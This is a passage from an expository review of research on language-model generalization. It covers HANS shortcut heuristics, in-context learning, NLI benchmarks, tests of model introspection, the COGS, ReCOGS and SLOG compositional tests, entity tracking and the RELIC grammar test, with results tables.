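They released all 100 copies, and others have used them to look for the source of the difference. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten copies that handled misleading word overlap best and the ten that handled it worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining a good copy to a bad one barely reduced MNLI accuracy if the switch came early in the network, but reduced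 it considerably if the switch came in roughly the last quarter. Two good copies, or two bad ones, combined well at any point. The copies apparently process sentences in much the same way at first and diverge near the end. The experiment distinguished the two groups using only MNLI sentences, without the HANS items on which they differ.

### From fine-tuning to prompts

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so a few unrepresentative examples might do less damage than fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of them. Mueller, Webson and colleagues, including Linzen, tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023).

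They began with the kind of question formation Linzen had used to explain inductive bias. The prompt gave eight examples in which moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one produce the same question. In the test sentences, the two rules produce different questions, as in *My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks*. Most models did well on new sentences like the examples, but their results varied widely when the rules produced different questions. Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on computer code, clearly beat a Llama 2 model twice its size. The researchers suggest that training on code helps because code contains so much nested structure.

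They then tested the models on HANS, with eight MNLI pairs as examples. They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include intermediate reasoning and the model writes out its own before answering. In this test, the reasoning described the grammar of the sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Direct answer, shortcut right | Direct answer, shortcut wrong | With reasoning, shortcut right | With reasoning, shortcut wrong |
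|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

With direct answers, most of these models did far better than the fine-tuned BERT on examples where the shortcuts fail, but most were still biased toward answering "entailment". Training on code gave no clear advantage this time. Writing out the reasoning often strengthened the bias, although it helped CodeLlama. Each figure comes from 300 pairs, so GPT-4's drop from 64% to 58% could be due to chance, while GPT-3's drop from 82% to 2% could not. The models date from 2023 or earlier and were imitating a reasoning format in a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about later models trained specifically to reason.

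*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which McCoy wrote with other colleagues, predicts errors from the problem a language model has to solve, whereas HANS starts with patterns in one data set. The paper divides the problem into the training task, the training text and the model's design. A system trained to predict words should do better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The paper adds that this view also makes models more impressive, since it is remarkable that a word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.

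McCoy and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 by testing o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models and was less affected by how likely the correct answer was, but it was still more accurate when that answer was likely.

### HANS and NLI today

Developers of large models have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that the GPT-3 paper was the only release paper for a large language model to include them, and the scores were low. They argued that the tests were still useful and ran five of them, including HANS, on six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. Accuracy on HANS was poor without examples in the prompt and improved sharply with even one. They also trained two further models and found almost no HANS items in the training text, so memorization is unlikely to explain those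 two models' results. However, their charts show overall accuracy on HANS, and a model that leans toward "entailment" can have the same overall accuracy as one that has partly learned the task.

Researchers still use HANS to test methods for removing shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose superficial patterns in MNLI and write a short program for each that could check any sentence pair for it. They kept the patterns that statistically predicted a label. Then they edited each pattern out of a sample of pairs, keeping the right answer the same, to see whether a classifier's prediction changed.

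This procedure rediscovered word overlap and negation without the researchers specifying them in advance. It also showed that models don't always use a pattern in the data as a shortcut. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of *always* or *every* in the first sentence with *never* or *no* in the second, even though it was a very strong clue to contradiction.

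Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT to make these patterns less useful. Its overall HANS score rose by 12.58 points to 64.99%, still well short of solving the test. RoBERTa scored 74.48% before any such retraining. Both models are small and old by current standards.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from other NLI tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MNLI sentences and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy eight large models kept:

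$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy on the changed or original sentences and $c$ is chance accuracy, which is one in three for MNLI. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on the original sentences, 56 points above chance. It kept 70% of that margin on the sentences without nouns, so it still got about 72% of them right.

The models might have memorized MNLI, so the researchers also made new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. In 168 pairs, the second sentence followed MNLI's style and included its usual clues. For another 148, the writers were told to avoid the best-known clues. When the nouns were removed, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). No model could have seen either set, so memorization can't explain the difference.

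But when the pairs kept their nouns, the models correctly classified 93–98% of those without the clues. They can evidently draw such inferences without the known clues, and they can also exploit the clues. A high MNLI score doesn't show which they did. Most of the new pairs had only one human checker, and the two sets differed in sentence length, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact percentages. The eight models included Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the only OpenAI model was an old one, GPT-4o. The study also did not measure word overlap, the first of the HANS shortcuts.

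Testing beyond the training distribution has spread in several forms. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 data set that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used, consists of pairs that people wrote to fool a particular model, so it is adversarial in Linzen's sense. Prasad helped develop Dynabench, a 2021 platform that collects such examples for several tasks. GenBench, a workshop on generalization research, held its second meeting in 2024.

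### Do models know their own states?

Linzen has applied the same reasoning to introspection, a model's ability to detect and report what is happening inside it. Several studies had concluded that language models can do this. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether superficial cues could produce the same results.

In one of the earlier experiments, researchers recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, and used them to sort sentences into two groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label others. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could observe its own activations. But the sentences in the two groups also differed in meaning. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's codes for the input words before any further processing, and the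 classifier did at least as well as the model. When they grouped the sentences in a way that had no systematic connection to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

A second experiment used sentences that contradicted facts the model had learned, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict how strongly its internal state favored one answer over the other. Llama 3 70B was right about the true answer 46% of the time. A classifier given only the initial codes for the two names, *France* and *Rome*, was right 50% of the time, and nothing in its input indicated a conflict.

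In the remaining experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic directly altered the activations of Claude models by adding a pattern that represents some concept, and the models sometimes reported the change. This result is harder to explain away because the input alone doesn't reveal the alteration. But in every trial with altered activations, the model's state was also unusual, so a correct report could mean either "my activations were altered" or "something is odd".

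Singh and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding trials in which only the prompt was unusual, for example because it told the model that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's result, but in these trials they often reported that their activations had been altered. Even when a third option let them answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not distinguish these trials from those in which their activations had been altered.

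The researchers do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive, finding on its own benchmark that leading models have access to facts about their own behavior that an outside observer could not infer. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Singh and colleagues regard such access as necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large would be right every time, using information no outsider had, without representing its own state in any richer sense. They argue that distinguishing such a program from real self-monitoring will ultimately require evidence about how the model produces its reports, as well as better tests of what it reports.

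## Tests of new combinations and of tracking meaning

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests compositional generalization, the ability to interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. For example, anyone who understands *John loves Mary* also understands *Mary loves John*, even on hearing it for the first time. Models in this test must translate English sentences into logical forms, formulas that represent the sentences' meanings. Minimal pairs and HANS don't require a model to spell out what a sentence means, because a minimal pair only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and HANS only requires a single label.

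### How COGS works

One training sentence is *A hedgehog ate the cake*. Its logical form has four parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x_4)` | Word 4 stands for the cake. |
| `hedgehog(x_1)` | Word 1 stands for a hedgehog. |
| `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | The hedgehog is the agent, which does the eating. |
| `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` | The cake is the theme, which gets eaten. |

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so `x_2` stands for the eating. The asterisk marks a noun that follows *the*. The model must write all the parts on one line, starting with the nouns marked by an asterisk.

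The training data contains no other sentence about hedgehogs, so the model has seen the word only as a subject. In the test, it becomes an object, as in *The baby liked the hedgehog*:

`*baby(x_1); *hedgehog(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)`

The training data includes many other nouns as objects, so the model has enough information to work this out. Its answer counts as correct only if every symbol matches.

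Kim and Linzen generated 24,155 training items from a small grammar of English. The out-of-distribution test has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences each. They trained two LSTMs and a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, from scratch on these data. All three got 96–99% of the in-distribution test right. Out of distribution, the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%. The Transformer's results varied greatly by case:

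| Seen in training | Tested on | Transformer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99 |
| Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. | 87 |
| Jane shipped the cake to John. | Jane shipped John the cake. | 58 |
| A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31 |
| Paula (the name alone) | The child helped Paula. | 0 |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0 |
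| Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. | 0 |

Eighteen of the 21 cases are lexical, in which a word appears in a structure the model saw with other words in training. In the other three, which are structural, a modified noun moves from object to subject, or phrases or clauses nest more deeply than in training. All three models scored at or near zero on the structural cases. Giving the models 100 training examples of each new word instead of one raised the Transformer's average to 63%, but it still got none of the structural cases right.

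### Meaning or notation?

Part of the failure came from the training procedure. Kim and Linzen stopped training when a model no longer improved on in-distribution examples, which is common practice. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that this was often much too early, because out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising after in-distribution accuracy had reached nearly 100%. Removing the early stop from the original code raised the Transformer's out-of-distribution accuracy from 35% to 65%, and other adjustments brought it to 81%. The in-distribution scores did not reflect these differences, a shortcoming Linzen himself has criticized in such scores.

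The structural cases, however, did not improve. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists the improved model at 95% on the 18 lexical cases and 0% on the three structural ones, for an average of 81%.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the notation was to blame. COGS writes each variable as three separate symbols: the letter `x`, an underscore and a number. Only the number carries information. They removed the other two symbols from every formula and retrained the Transformer. On sentences like *James rolled Paula*, where the model has seen the name only by itself, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1%. (Their Transformer started well above Kim and Linzen's 0% on this case, probably because they trained it for longer.)

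The likely reason is how often `x` follows a comma in the training formulas. The correct formula ends in `roll.theme(x_1, Paula)`, so the model has to write a name after a comma. In training, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times, while *Emma*, the most common name, does so 4,279 times. The model therefore strongly tends to write `x` there. Without the prefix, many different numbers follow commas, and no single symbol dominates.

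The notation also made nesting harder. Deeper sentences are longer, so their formulas contain position numbers that the model never saw in training. When Wu and colleagues joined training examples end to end, which adds length but no deeper nesting, performance on nested clauses improved greatly. This fits the original paper's finding that 90.3% of the errors on nesting were formulas that ended too early.

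ReCOGS, their revised test, was still hard. It replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables, since `table(46)` and `table(1)` mean the same thing. A model can no longer copy a word's position into the formula and has to keep track of which number stands for which thing. Both of their models did worse without position numbers to copy. On modified subjects, as in *The cake on the table burned*, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%, though both were nearly perfect on the kinds of sentences they were trained on.

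Other evidence suggests that notation was only part of the problem. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) had the pretrained model BART produce the grammatical structure of COGS sentences instead of their logical forms. BART still did poorly on the structural cases. Two systems that explicitly build a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts scored above 98% on COGS as a whole.

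### SLOG and the results of 2026

Only three of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so a model can fail all three and still get a good average. *SLOG*, by Li, Donatelli and colleagues including Kim and Linzen (2023), added 17 structural cases, including ones with relative clauses, questions and clauses nested in the middle of other clauses.

Results on COGS and SLOG mean different things for pretrained models and models trained from scratch. A pretrained model has almost certainly read sentences with *hedgehog* as an object, so the gap in the COGS training data is not a real gap for it. Wu and colleagues trained all their models from scratch to avoid this problem. The best SLOG scores all come from systems with a pretrained component:

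| System | Pretrained part | How it combines meanings | SLOG accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | Learned | 27.1 |
| LLaMA | Whole model | Learned | 40.1 |
| T5 | Whole model | Learned | 40.6 |
| AM-Parser | BERT | Hand-written rules | 70.8 |
| Wei, learned rules (2026) | BERT | Learned from worked parses | 67.3 |
| Wei, directional rules (2026) | BERT | Hand-written rules | 75.9 |
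| Wei, directional rules (2026) | DeBERTa | Hand-written rules | 90.7 |

Pretraining helped, but scores still fell when phrases were nested more deeply. LLaMA, an early Meta model, scored 98.9% on prepositional phrases nested three deep and 20.6% on those nested five to twelve deep.

The 90.7% comes from Wei (2026), *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*. A small network on top of DeBERTa, a pretrained model, gives each word one of 26 types. The type specifies what the word combines with and on which side. The verb *ate*, for example, needs a noun phrase on each side. Fixed rules then assemble the sentence. With BERT instead of DeBERTa, the system's lead over AM-Parser is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the lead with DeBERTa is not.

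This is a good way to build a parser for SLOG, but it is weaker evidence that a network can learn to combine meanings, because Wei supplied the rules and designed four of the types for the relative clauses and questions in the test. The learned-rules system in Wei's *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It solved 11 of the 17 cases almost perfectly but scored zero on several others, and its training material still included step-by-step parses built with rules Wei chose. The T5 and LLaMA figures date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what the largest current models can do.

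### Does language follow strict rules?

In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that people learn a huge number of "constructions", patterns that pair a form with a function and limit what can fill their slots. They reject the assumption, which they find behind tests like COGS, that people apply general rules to every word of the right category. For example, the construction *X is the new Y* allows *50 is the new 40*, but *Orange is the new oil* makes little sense.

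Their example from COGS is generalizing from *Jane gave the cake to John* to *Jane gave John the cake*. Which form a speaker chooses depends on what the listener already knows, the speaker's dialect and how often the verb occurs in each pattern. A model that doesn't treat the two forms as interchangeable may therefore be behaving like a person.

COGS tests how sentences are interpreted, not whether speakers would say them. *Explain him the problem* sounds wrong to most English speakers, but they still know who is supposed to explain what to whom.

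The objection also affects some cases much more than others. Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, sort the 21 cases into groups. In six cases, a verb switches between patterns, such as active and passive, and the assumption that verbs behave alike matters most in these. Kim and Linzen knew that the assumption is false in general, since *Emma donated the book to the museum* is fine and *Emma donated the museum the book* is not, so they used only verbs that do switch. COGS can therefore show that a model generalizes, but not that it avoids generalizing to verbs that don't switch.

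In separate work with Cara Leong, which Weissweiler and colleagues cite, Linzen studied how language models learn when not to generalize. English speakers accept *The meeting lasted one hour* but not *One hour was lasted by the meeting*. Leong and Linzen found that a language model learns similar exceptions from ordinary text, then altered the training text to find out how. How often a verb appeared in the passive affected whether the model accepted it there, while the verb's meaning had no significant effect. The effect of frequency is much as Weissweiler and colleagues would expect.

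Twelve other COGS cases put a familiar word in a new role, and the objection barely applies to them. In every dialect, *The baby liked the hedgehog* means that the hedgehog was liked. Some of these cases also require attention to individual verbs. *The cobra froze* and *The hippo giggled* have the same form, but the hippo does the giggling, while the freezing happens to the cobra.

The evidence from the three structural cases is mixed. People have trouble with very deep nesting but can understand three to five levels, where Kim and Linzen's models also failed. The case of modified subjects is more doubtful because, as Wu and colleagues note, a learner who has seen modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them. Children do hear some modified subjects, however. In a corpus of speech to children, Kim and Linzen counted 13, compared with over 100 modified objects.

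Even if the objection is right, it can't explain the low scores. The Transformer did best on the six verb patterns, the cases most open to the objection, averaging 60%. Without them, its overall score would fall from 35% to about 25%. Also, 12% of its errors were malformed formulas, often missing the last parenthesis, a mistake unrelated to how people use verbs.

### Keeping track of what a text has introduced

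COGS tests the meaning of single sentences, but readers also have to remember what a text has told them so far. A writer can use *it* to describe the dog after *Arthur owns a dog*, but not after *Arthur doesn't own a dog*, because then there is no dog to describe. Linguists call the people and things that a text introduces in this way discourse entities.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, adapted minimal pairs to test this. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a context $C$ and compared the probabilities of two continuations. One, $R$, refers back to the dog (*It has a red collar*). The other, $N$, fits either context (*It is not a big deal*). They calculated

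$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid C) + P(N \mid C)}$$

Suppose that after *John owns a dog*, a model gives the collar sentence a probability of 0.003 and the control 0.001. The collar sentence's share of their combined probability is 75%. If the probabilities are reversed after *John doesn't own a dog*, the share drops to 25%, and the model passes. Using the control prevents an unrelated but very likely continuation in one context from distorting the comparison.

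The models passed almost all items with negation, with *wants to*, and contrasting *managed to* with *failed to*. They were at chance on items contrasting *know* with *doubt*, where people's answers were also less clear than the theory predicts. After *I doubt that Carla got a pet rat*, many people chose *It is very noisy at night*, apparently taking the noise as a reason for the doubt.

The models may have achieved these good results by learning only that an *it* after a negated clause often refers to nothing in particular. So the second experiment put two nouns in each context, as in *Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat*. Here *The shirt is blue* should be more probable than *The hat is blue*, and detecting a negation somewhere in the context isn't enough to get this right. All the models had trouble with these items, and their answers were not systematic.

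Kim and Schuster went on to test whether models can follow changes to the things a text describes. In their 2023 test, a model reads what seven boxes contain, then up to twelve operations, and has to state the final contents. Here is a shortened item with three boxes:

| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting contents | key | map, cup | coin |
| Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 1. | key, cup | map | coin |
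| Remove the key from Box 1. | cup | map | coin |

The model has to infer that Box 1 contains only the cup, because the text never states it. No operation affects Box 3, so the model can copy that answer from the first line. For this reason, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), which used the same test, counted boxes with no operations separately. This control matters because Kim and Schuster showed that trivial cases accounted for most of the accuracy in a 2021 study, which had reported that a network's activations reveal the state of each entity.

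Models trained mainly on ordinary text failed the box test, even at 175 billion parameters (weights). GPT-3.5, which had extra training on computer code, was the first to succeed. The 2024 study found the same link between code training and success in models with public weights. A 13-billion-parameter model tracked the boxes reliably after training on 500 billion additional tokens (words or pieces of words) of code, and a 7-billion-parameter one needed about 2 trillion. Code may help because programmers also have to track variables as their values change.

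However, the task itself resembles a computer program. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, wrote short, more natural stories in which people carry objects from place to place. The 48 people they tested chose the right final location 79.3% of the time, and a model with only 410 million parameters did about as well. Two models with 70 billion parameters or slightly more were nearly perfect, including on stories where people's accuracy dropped.

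The small models' success depended on the format. They succeeded when the researchers compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong location, where guessing gives 50%. When models without instruction training had to write the answer, they did no better than chance. The task is easier than listing a box's contents because each question is about only one object. People also had 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer, limits that don't apply to a model. The study makes it unlikely that tracking itself requires a huge model or special training on code, but it doesn't show that a small model could solve the box task.

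*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how pretrained models internally update their record of an entity when the entity's state changes. Earlier work of this kind on full-scale models had looked only at situations that stay the same.

### RELIC

A fixed test loses its value once models solve it or train on it. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, a team that included Linzen, designed a test that can generate new and harder items indefinitely. The prompt contains an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. A tiny grammar might have these rules:

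- S → A B
- B → A B
- A → `t1`
- B → `t2`

The string `t1 t1 t2` is valid because S becomes A B, the A becomes `t1`, and the B becomes another A B, which yields `t1 t2`. The string `t2 t1` is invalid because every string must begin with an A, and A can only become `t1`.

The real grammars have up to several hundred rules, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. Because a program invents the grammars at random, a model has almost certainly never seen them. This avoids the problem that nobody outside a company knows what its models trained on. The objection about strict rules doesn't apply either, since these languages follow strict rules by definition. For the same reason, though, a good score is less informative about human language.

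Petty and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best at 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 got 53.9%. Many models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance with the largest grammars.

The mathematics of the task also predicts how much work a correct answer takes. For a grammar with $G$ rules and a string of length $\ell$, standard methods need a number of steps proportional to

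$$G \cdot \ell^3$$

Doubling the string's length therefore means about eight times as much work, but the models' written reasoning peaked early, at around a tenth of the length the researchers allowed, and then got shorter as the strings got longer. GPT-4.1's visible reasoning shifted from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, but its length followed the same pattern, so o3 probably began to guess as well.

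Much stronger models have appeared since. A model that can run code could write a short parser and solve these items easily, so the test is informative only about reasoning in text. For stronger models, researchers can enlarge the grammars and lengthen the strings. They can also create invalid strings by minimally altering valid ones, instead of using random sequences of symbols as they have so far. The published code already includes that option.
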